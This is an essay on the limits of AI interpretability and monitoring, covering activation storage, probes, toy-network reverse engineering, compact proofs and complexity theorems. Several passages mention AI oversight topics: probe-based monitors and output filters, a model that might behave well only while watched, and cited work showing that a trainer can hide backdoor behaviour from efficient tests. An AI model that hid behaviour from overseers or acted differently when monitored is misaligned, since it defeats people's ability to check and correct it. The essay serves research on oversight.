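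A company that serves the public would never look at most of the activations it stored. Suppose that storing a conversation's activations for 100 days costs a tenth as much as rerunning the conversation to recompute them, and that investigators examine one conversation in every 1,000. Storing the activations for all 1,000 would then cost as much as 100 reruns, but the investigators would need only one. Storage would be cheaper only if they examined more than one conversation in ten.

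Storage does become cheaper relative to rerunning as models get larger, because doubling a model's width doubles its activations but roughly quadruples the arithmetic that produces them. From Gemma 2 9B to the imaginary model, that relative cost would fall to about a third, which is too little to make up for a hundredfold difference.

The developers must also keep every version of the model they have used, the code, and any hidden instructions they placed before the user's text. If the model searched the web or read files, they need to save what it found. All of this is small compared with exabytes of activations, but a company that saved only what users typed could not repeat the run.

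#### Privacy

A company can rerun a conversation to recover its activations only if it has kept the text. People tell language models about their illnesses and their employers' plans, and the company may have promised, or be legally required, to delete such conversations.

Storing the activations instead of the text would not get around this. Anyone with the embedding table can look up which token a set of initial activations belongs to. A complete record of the activations therefore contains the whole conversation in another form, so a company that is not allowed to keep the text should not keep the activations either. Chip makers have a similar problem. Mishra and colleagues warn that debugging hardware can expose secrets such as cryptographic keys, and that well-known hacks have exploited it.

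#### Acting in time

A rerun also comes too late to prevent anything. To stop a model that is about to delete a company's files or help somebody make a weapon, a developer has to read the relevant activations during the forward pass and act on them before the next step.

Monitoring requires access to the signals as they occur, but it doesn't require storing them. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, can read the 10,000 numbers in a token's stream, produce a single score and discard the numbers. The circuits that Singh and colleagues add to a chip also compress signals as they occur, though their purpose is to find a fault afterwards. In both cases, engineers avoid storing huge amounts of data by deciding in advance what to extract. With a probe, they also have to know which property they are looking for.

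### What developers could record in full

A complete record of a single incident can fit on an ordinary disk. For a conversation of 10,000 tokens, the imaginary model's stream and neurons take up 120 gigabytes, and the attention proportions add about one terabyte. Long tasks are harder to record because the number of proportions grows with the square of the length. If a model works on its own for a million tokens, the stream and neurons take up 12 terabytes, but the proportions take up 10 petabytes, nearly half as much as Lieberum and colleagues stored in total. Many models reduce this by letting some of their layers attend only to nearby tokens. Investigators would probably save the stream and recompute the proportions for the few heads that interested them.

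Developers could also record a sample. At a trillion tokens a day, recording one conversation in a million would produce 12 terabytes of data a day, excluding the proportions. That is enough to show which activations are normal and how they change when the company releases a new version, but it is close to useless for catching rare failures. If the average conversation has 1,000 tokens, the company handles a billion conversations a day. A failure that occurs in one in ten million conversations would happen 100 times a day, but the sample would include an example only about once every 27 years.

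It is physically possible to record every signal from every user's conversation, and a company with enough money could buy the disks. It would have to store 12 exabytes a day, and collecting them would slow down its service. The company could almost always recover the same signals from 4 terabytes of saved data. It might not be able to recover signals affected by hardware faults, but those faults are a poor reason to record everything. It also couldn't recover signals from conversations it isn't allowed to keep, and the need to delete those conversations is a reason against recording everything.

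Chip engineers have a better way to choose what to record than picking at random. Mishra and colleagues describe triggers, which start recording one signal only when another has a particular value. Developers of language models can similarly run a probe on every conversation and save those that set it off, either as activations or as text to rerun later. This makes full recording practical for the cases that matter, provided they set off the probe. Unlike chip designers, who have to guess before manufacture which signals will reveal a fault, model developers can revise their guess at any time. They still need to know something about what a dangerous pattern looks like before recording starts.

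## Small systems in which every signal was recorded

Recording every signal takes a lot of resources in a large model but almost none in a small enough system. Researchers can therefore use small systems to test whether a complete record leads to understanding. They have tried this on an old computer chip and on several tiny neural networks, with mixed results.

### A chip that engineers already understood

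In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine whose workings are taught to undergraduates, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and used this to build a simulator. The simulator records the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

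*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had already described a similar experiment, in which an imaginary neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that those with a faulty display all have a damaged video card, which raises the question of whether this finding explains how the computer works. Jonas and Kording could run such an experiment and compare the results with the right answer.

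Engineers describe the chip as a hierarchy. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. One such part adds the numbers held in two registers, which are small stores that hold one number each. This part contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard analyses would lead towards this description. They used the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

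They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm that sorts transistors by their connections. It found several "types" in one region of the chip, including one that stores data and one that controls the registers. These groups reflect real functions, but the transistors are all physically of one type, and sorting them didn't reveal how the chip computes anything.

Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each into its "on" state, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Of these transistors, 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 1,565 for none, and 186 for exactly one. The 186 belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, and presumably one game needed a particular circuit before its first frame and the other two didn't. A researcher could misread this result as evidence that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

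Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's activity against some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording similarly plotted each transistor's switching rate against the brightness of the most recent pixel. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness. The researchers knew from the chip's design that the five they presented had no direct role in setting brightness, and suspected that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game.

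A model that assumed transistors switch independently failed badly at predicting how often many of them switched together, even though most pairs in a sample of 64 showed little or no correlation. Averaging the activity within regions of the chip produced rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Another method tested whether one region's past activity helped predict another's future activity. It correctly found some connections, including the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall.

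Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns over time. One of these closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important to the chip's operation, but knowing that they exist does little to explain how the chip processes information.

All these methods relate activity to something else, such as a game, a pixel or another transistor. None of them searches for parts that combine into larger parts. Jonas and Kording say they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip had any. They would also have needed to know about binary numbers, because without that idea an adder looks like just a cluster of transistors that tend to switch at related times.

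#### Were the games a fair test?

One could object that the experiment's design made failure likely, because starting a video game runs many of the chip's circuits at once. An electrical engineer would have made the chip add pairs of numbers repeatedly and looked for the transistors whose states depended on the numbers. Jonas and Kording largely accept this objection. They say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also acknowledge that they simulated only start-up, and that their method for finding patterns detects only linear relationships.

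They reply that neuroscientists are in the same position, because it is extremely difficult to get an animal to use only one part of its brain. They conclude only that neuroscientists would fail to understand a microprocessor "given the approaches they are currently taking", not that they could never understand one.

This defence works for neuroscience but less well for language models, because interpretability researchers can choose any input and repeat it as often as they like. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that they will fail, but much better evidence that a complete record isn't enough, since Jonas and Kording had one and still needed to know what to look for. It also gives reason to be cautious about removing components to see what breaks and listing the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron. Interpretability researchers use both methods, usually without a circuit diagram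 that could reveal a mistake like the Donkey Kong transistor.

### A network that adds on a circle

Neural networks trained on simple tasks are a closer comparison, because nobody designed their internal workings. The best-known example adds numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock because the numbers start again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do addition modulo 113, which works the same way with 113 numbers instead of 12, so that 100 + 20 gives 7.

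The network has one layer, with 4 attention heads and 512 neurons, and each token's stream contains 128 numbers, which implies roughly 227,000 weights. The network reads a, b and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Only 12,769 questions exist, so the researchers could run them all and record every activation. They trained the network on 30 percent of the questions. It quickly memorised those, but began to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training questions.

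#### The algorithm

The network places numbers on a circle and adds angles. Take a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. The attention heads and neurons then compute

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

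These are the coordinates of the point at the sum of the two angles. A sum that goes past a full turn carries on from the beginning of the circle, which is exactly what addition modulo 113 requires. The last weights compare this point with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

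#### How the researchers checked it

Their first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that only six frequencies had more than negligible strength in the embedding. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

The researchers then examined the weights that convert neuron activations into scores. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost everything in these weights. When they used the same weights to read the neurons, they found the values that the trigonometric identities predict. A formula with five adjustable numbers reproduced 95 percent of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million scores.

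In the most convincing tests, the researchers changed the network. They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from simple formulas, and the network's accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's error much larger. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the error by 70 percent, so the parts of the scores that the account doesn't explain seem to make the network's answers slightly worse.

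Nanda and colleagues say they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, which seems fair, although they didn't explain every activation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduced the result and calls the algorithm "completely understandable". Researchers have all four kinds of knowledge from the first section for this network: they have every number, can say what the main patterns stand for, know why the network gives each answer, and can work out its answers without running it.

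Nanda and colleagues could see the circular method developing gradually during training, long before the network's performance on new questions suddenly improved, but they had no general way to predict when the improvement would come. They also note that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

### The same answers by a different method

One such analysis does not cover every network that does the same task, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained networks to add modulo 59. Standard transformers used the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues call the Clock. When they fixed the attention proportions so that a network always mixed its inputs equally, it learned a different method.

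This algorithm is called the Pizza. The network again places a and b on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, much like finding which slice of pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy for neurons to compute, whereas the Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention can do.

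The Pizza has a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre of the circle, although the sums are different. The formulas for the scores show the same problem:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they isolated one of its circles at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. The network answered 33 percent of questions correctly with only one circle, and 91 percent with the three main ones. The complete network answered every question correctly, because pairs that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another.

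Checking only the final answers would not have distinguished these two networks. Neither would looking at the embeddings, because both networks arrange the numbers in circles.

Many other networks used neither method. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had clearly circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The researchers deliberately varied the strength of attention, so these percentages may not hold for ordinary transformers. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for future work to analyze in detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract description for the various methods, so they may be more alike than they appear.

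*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network multiplies numbers modulo 113 by adding exponents. This works because every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. Earlier researchers had applied the Fourier transform that works for addition, found every frequency at once, and concluded that networks must multiply by some less interpretable method. The paper attributes this result to their choice of transform. A transform suited to multiplication reduced the signals to a few frequencies and revealed the method, which recording more activations would not have done.

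### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of a network can sound right and still leave out something important. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by using them to prove that a network reaches a minimum accuracy. They trained 151 networks, each with a single attention head and no neurons, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks gave the right answer 99.92 percent of the time on average.

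The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to into the output.

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a percentage from a network's weights, and the argument shows that the network's true accuracy is never lower than this, whatever the weights are. If the explanation doesn't cover some part of the network, the proof must assume that this part lowers accuracy as much as it could, so a poor explanation leads to a low guaranteed accuracy.

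The researchers tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs. The table shows the average guarantee for three of them and the number of arithmetic operations, which measures the proof's length.

| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Splits the network into its separate paths and checks a much smaller set of inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
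| Also uses the explanation of how attention and copying work | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The longest proof checks every possible input, so it gives perfect prediction without explaining how the network works. This is possible only because there are so few inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Proofs about such a model would have to be short, and in these experiments the shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees.

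Some of this weakness comes from the explanations. In some of the other short proofs, for example, the researchers treat attention as if it depended only on the size of a number, which is nearly but not exactly true. Proofs that make this kind of simplification gave better guarantees for networks that fit it more closely. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations on both accuracy and simplicity.

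The rest of the difficulty may be harder to remove. After the researchers explained the main pattern in each of the matrices that determine attention, small irregular remainders were left. In the real network these mostly cancel out, but a proof that doesn't explain why they cancel must assume the worst case, in which they all add up. This made the possible error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the guarantee was useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. If they are right, larger networks could pose a serious problem, because errors would pass through many more layers. Their networks had one layer and no neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the problem would grow.

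### Where full explanations stop

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of even smaller networks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

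ARC counts something as an explanation only if it yields an estimate of the network's performance that is derived from the weights, not from trying examples. ARC judges the estimate by whether it is at least as accurate as one made from random examples with the same amount of computing.

To judge whether an understanding is *full*, ARC adds up the coincidences that the explanation leaves unexplained. If the explanation relies on a weight being positive when it could just as well have been negative, that counts as one bit of surprise. The total should be no larger than the number of bits that training needed to select this network from all the others. An explanation over this limit relies on coincidences that training didn't have to arrange one by one, so it probably leaves out a simpler reason for them.

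The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and two neurons. Its task is to pick the second-largest of its inputs, which is the smaller one because it reads only two numbers. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC showed that the network's decision depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers, and that the weightings differ across six regions of possible inputs. In four regions the weightings guarantee the right answer. In the other two, training had made the two weightings equal to within one part in about 2,000, and the remaining mismatch accounts for the error rate. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC considers a plausible match for what training had to select.

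Checking every region doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth. The 32-weight network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC explained it by using approximate symmetries to check many regions together. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as trying random examples, but ARC is less sure that this explanation counts as a full understanding.

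ARC has not managed to explain a network with 432 weights, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. Its researchers worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others compute the largest number with one of the recent inputs left out. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have dense connections to one another. The researchers used what they had learned to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on examples.

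Nanda and colleagues could explain a network with about 227,000 weights, but ARC cannot fully explain one with 432. This is partly because the two groups set different standards. Nanda and colleagues showed that their formulas could stand in for most of the network, but they didn't derive its accuracy from the weights. Different standards can't be the whole reason, because ARC's account would be incomplete by either one. The larger network's task, modular addition, also has an elegant solution that mathematicians already knew, and the network repeats it in hundreds of neurons. The smaller network has only 16 neurons for a messier task, and may have to use each of them for several purposes.

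ARC argues that researchers probably won't fully understand models with billions of weights until they can easily understand models with a few hundred. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to cover that ability. The argument is persuasive if the goal is a complete explanation, but it is less relevant to Amodei's narrower goal of detecting most problems.

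### From known tasks to unknown ones

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what the system was supposed to do. Nanda and colleagues knew that their network added modulo 113, and Gross and colleagues could check every answer against the true maximum. Jonas and Kording had the chip's entire design, though they used it only to judge their results. Nobody has a list of the tasks that a language model performs internally, and many of those tasks, such as judging whether a joke is suitable for a funeral, have no agreed formula that researchers could look for. Some researchers have made larger models easier to test by planting a hidden objective in them, but those tests also depend on someone already knowing the answer.

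The failures don't prove that large models are beyond explanation either. Multiplication modulo 113 seemed to have no simple structure until somebody chose the right transform, and researchers with a better idea may also find structure in the 432-weight network. Certain questions about networks are provably intractable in the worst case, but a trained network need not be a worst case. A large model could also contain many individually simple mechanisms, and researchers could then explain only those that matter for a particular purpose.

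## What mathematical proofs say about complete knowledge

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no computer program can reliably answer questions about what every other program does. Several papers apply his theorem to AI, but it doesn't cover a single forward pass of a language model. If it did, developers could never have a general method for checking that a model is safe, however many of its signals they recorded. Other proofs do apply to a forward pass, but they concern how long it would take to find an answer, and they don't establish whether trained models are among the hard cases.

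### Rice's theorem

The theorem covers any question about a program's behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, it covers whether a program ever prints instructions for making a nerve agent, but not whether the program is longer than 100 lines, which is a fact about its text that anyone can check by counting.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A checker that always answered the nerve agent question correctly could be used to do this. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first, discards its output and then prints the instructions. The second program prints them only if the first one stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether it does. Since Turing proved that no program can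 do this for every program, no such checker exists.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) prove that no program can decide, for every AI system, whether a "judge" function, which accepts or rejects each output, would accept everything the system produces. The proof rules out a method that works for all systems, but not an answer for a particular one. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes the same point about Rice's theorem. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI from components whose properties they have already proved, instead of training an arbitrary system and checking it afterwards.

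Versions of the theorem about neural networks assume that some quantity is unlimited. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends the theorem to idealised networks that feed their activations back into themselves. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proves that no program can reverse-engineer every circuit if each node can take infinitely many values. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that nobody can decide any non-trivial question about whether an artificial general intelligence is aligned. It assumes that the system is Turing-complete, meaning that it could carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

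A forward pass doesn't meet these conditions. It goes through a fixed number of layers and stops. An activation stored in two bytes has at most 65,536 possible values. The context window limits how much text the model can take in, so the number of possible inputs is also finite. A checker could in principle run the model on all of them and look at the results, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. The same paper on unverifiability uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that an AI could be safe without anyone being able to prove it. But for a single forward pass, a list of all the inputs and outputs would be a proof, although an extremely long one.

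### Why nobody can try every input

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The number of different prompts that are exactly 1,000 tokens long, or about two pages of text, is

128,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁵¹⁰⁷

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If there were one computer for every atom, and each had tested a quadrillion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10¹¹³ prompts by now. Many models accept prompts far longer than two pages.

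The problem gets worse when a model runs in a loop. Even when giving a single answer, a model might never produce the token that marks the end of the text, so developers set a maximum length. An agent is a program that runs the model again and again, often letting it write files and read them back later. With unlimited storage, such a system could run forever, and Rice's theorem could apply to it. Real storage is finite, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a computer by going through all its states would take a much bigger computer, and checking that one would take a bigger one still. They propose giving every agent a counter that forces it to finish after a limited number of steps.

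They also describe a way to get a guarantee without examining the model. A filter runs the judge on each output and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless reply, so the system can never release an output that the judge would reject, whatever model is inside. This perfectly predicts one property of the system without describing or explaining how the model works. They note that defining the judge is the hard part. A judge for nerve agent recipes would have to recognise one written in Finnish, in computer code, or spread over ten innocent-looking answers.

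### Proving things about whole ranges of inputs

Mathematicians can avoid trying inputs one at a time. Many networks are made of neurons that output zero when their total is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. This function, called a ReLU, works like a switch that is either on or off. For any given setting of the switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. A standard method called the simplex algorithm can then check efficiently whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output.

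Checking a network is hard because n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and a checker may have to consider a large share of them. For 300 neurons, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A forbidden input is therefore easy to verify once somebody has found it, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

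One reason for the difficulty is that these neurons can act as logic gates. When x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". These gates can be combined into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its input solves a given logic puzzle. A program that could quickly tell whether any given network ever outputs 1 could therefore quickly tell whether any such puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether these puzzles have solutions is the best-known NP-complete problem.

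Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved useful properties of real networks. They studied 45 prototypes for a collision-avoidance system on unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. The networks read the speed and course of two aircraft and advise one of them whether to turn. The researchers proved, for example, that a network would always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 such neurons.

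Their program puts off deciding whether a switch is on or off for as long as it can, and many switches turn out not to matter. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to image-recognition networks, also notes that the program often doesn't need to split a problem into its on and off versions. But the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that the running time can still grow enormously.

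This success doesn't carry over to language models. The imaginary model described earlier has 4 million neurons and uses all of them for every token. Its attention heads also multiply activations by one another, so fixing the switches wouldn't reduce the rest to simple addition. Developers would also have to write the property they want to prove as a formula, which is easy for the distance between two aircraft but much harder for whether an answer is honest.

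### The cost of explaining one decision

Someone who wants to know why a lender's model refused a mortgage may not need a proof about every application. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines four questions that person might ask. The models it covers take a list of yes-or-no facts and return a yes or no. The table shows which questions a computer can always answer quickly for three kinds of model. One kind, a decision diagram, is a generalised flow chart. Another, a perceptron, adds up weighted facts and returns yes if the total is high enough.

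| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multi-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k facts reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Are these facts enough to guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do any k facts guarantee it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| How many applications that share these facts get a yes? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

"Hard" means that no fast method exists if the standard assumptions about computation are correct. "Harder still" means that the question would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly. In every row, the question is at least as hard for the network as for the other two models, which fits the common opinion that networks are harder to interpret. A computer can quickly approximate the count in the last row for a perceptron, but not for a network. But finding the shortest sufficient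 reason is hard even for a decision tree, which works like a flow chart.

Barceló and colleagues proved, under further assumptions and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, that the question about reversing a decision is harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. They acknowledge that their ranking depends on which questions one asks, and they don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

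All these results assume that whoever answers the question knows every weight in the network and can therefore compute every activation. Measuring another internal signal would add no information. The difficulty is in working out what the weights and activations imply about inputs the network hasn't received.

### The cost of finding a circuit

The four questions above concern a model's inputs, but interpretability researchers more often want to know which neurons perform a computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies the same kind of mathematics to the search for circuits, which are sets of connected neurons that together carry out a step of the computation.

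One way to simplify a network is to find the smallest set of neurons that still gives the same answer when all the others are switched off. The network that adds modulo 113 has 512 neurons, which form about 10¹⁵⁴ possible sets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no shortcut always works. Deciding whether a small enough set exists is NP-complete for a single input. If the set has to give the right answer for all inputs, the problem belongs to the harder class in the table above. It stays hard in networks with few layers, and the researchers also ruled out five kinds of approximate solution.

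Similar results hold for finding a small set of neurons that changes the answer when researchers remove it, or when they overwrite its activations with those from another prompt. Even counting the circuits that meet these criteria is hard.

Some useful questions turned out to be easy:

- Which neurons respond strongly to every text in one group and weakly to every text in another? A researcher only has to record the activations and compare them, so complete access does answer this question.
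- Which set of neurons is enough to produce this answer, and can the researcher name one neuron in it that the set can't do without? She can switch off neurons one by one until the answer changes. The last one is indispensable to the set that was left, though other neurons in that set may be superfluous.
- Does the answer survive the removal of any combination of these few neurons? For 20 neurons, she can try all combinations in about a million runs.

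The easy questions mostly yield descriptions and partial explanations. The hard problems are finding the shortest explanation and finding one that holds for every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this accounts for some mixed results in practice. A popular automated method goes through a model's components one at a time, removing each if doing so makes little difference. Because it runs quickly, it probably can't solve those hard problems in general, but it suits the easier search for a circuit with one part known to be indispensable. The circuits it finds may therefore contain unnecessary parts, or match the model on the tested prompts and fail on others.

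Their proofs concern networks made only of MLP layers. The researchers consider the results relevant to language models because transformers contain such layers. But the results are about individual neurons, and the researchers suggest that questions about larger or more abstract parts might be easier.

### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

A proof that a problem is hard in the worst case shows that any fast method will fail on some networks, but those might be networks nobody would ever train, such as one built to encode a difficult logic puzzle. Software regularly solves large NP-complete problems from industry because they have structure the software can exploit. The aircraft networks apparently had helpful structure too, as did the network that adds on a circle. These theorems therefore don't show that nobody can explain a particular language model. Barceló and colleagues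 list their focus on the worst case as a limitation.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes them easy to interpret, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Different methods of finding circuits often disagree about the same behaviour, and many circuits don't work as they should when researchers test them. They also suggest that worst-case analysis gives a lower bound on the problem's difficulty in practice, which goes too far, because a worst-case proof sets no minimum difficulty for any particular network. The failures would also occur if the networks were easy to interpret but the methods were still crude, as the methods for interpreting multiplication modulo 113 once were.

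The 432-weight network that ARC couldn't explain is evidence that a network can be hard to explain even when the search is short. Its 16 neurons form only 65,536 possible sets, and a computer could test all of them. ARC's researchers seem to lack the right idea about what the network is doing, and none of these theorems measures how hard it is to find that idea.

The worst case matters more to a developer who wants a guarantee. In their compact proofs, for instance, Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst about whatever they left unexplained. Someone can also create a bad case deliberately. Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, cites cryptographic work showing that whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights.

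### When several explanations pass the same tests

Finding an explanation that passes every test doesn't establish that it is the only one. Imagine a network that reads two numbers, a and b, each of them 0 or 1, and says yes if exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

p = ReLU(a − b)

q = ReLU(b − a)

r = ReLU(a + b)

s = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network says yes if p + q + r − 2s is greater than 0.5. Here is every activation it can produce:

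| a, b | p | q | r | s | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

One researcher switches off r and s and finds that the answers don't change. She concludes that the network compares its inputs, with p activating when a is larger and q when b is larger. Another researcher switches off p and q instead, and the answers still don't change. He concludes that the network counts, with r adding up the ones and s cancelling the total when there are two. Each remaining pair gives the right answer every time, and needs both neurons to do so. Both researchers have the complete record of the network, all 16 activations, but they can't determine from it which explanation is right.

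In this case, the researchers could settle the dispute by comparing their findings, which would show that the network does both. In a large model, they would have to find all the circuits that could produce the behaviour, and even counting them is hard. Exhaustive searches of small trained networks have also found several circuits for the same behaviour.

The same activations can often be divided into patterns in more than one way, so it is also ambiguous what a model's parts are. For example, training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same model can produce different dictionaries of patterns.

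Every model has a complete explanation in its full arithmetic, which its developers already have. There may also be several short explanations in human terms, with no guarantee that one of them is the best. One response is to require only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour and let people control it, not that it be unique. Both accounts above predict every answer for the four possible inputs, but they disagree if someone enters 0.5 for both numbers. The comparing circuit then gives a total of 0 and outputs no, while the counting circuit gives 1 and outputs yes, as does the whole network. Developers can accept several explanations as long as they agree about the inputs that matter, but some of those will be inputs that nobody has tried.

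### Arguments that go beyond the proofs

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can fully explain, predict or monitor advanced AI. But he defines monitoring so strictly that failure is almost certain. Under his definition, a monitor must accurately predict which advanced capabilities, alone or in any combination, the system might show for every possible input. This is far more than a company attempts when it watches for signs of one dangerous request.

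Yampolskiy cites proofs, including a result by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann about whether an observer can always tell from a robot's program that it will obey given rules, but most of his own arguments are not proofs. He points out that people react much more slowly than computers, that large models have shown skills their developers didn't expect, and that a system might behave well only while someone is watching. These are good reasons to expect monitoring to be difficult, but he goes on to call it impossible. At one point he writes that emergent properties cannot be detected in advance "by definition", which makes the conclusion true but provides no evidence about AI. Elsewhere he says that predicting specific capabilities may be possible.

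He also compares monitoring to quantum physics, where nobody can know both a particle's exact position and its exact velocity, and says engineers have to stop a system from learning before they can assess its state. But ordinary language models have already stopped learning by the time people use them, and a hook can copy an activation without changing it.

Yampolskiy also relies on *computational irreducibility*, an idea from the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram. According to this idea, the only way to find out what certain complex systems will do is to follow them step by step. Yampolskiy suggests that advanced AI systems are like this, but this is a conjecture that nobody has proved for a trained language model. It is false of at least one small transformer, the network that adds modulo 113, because a formula gives that network's answers.

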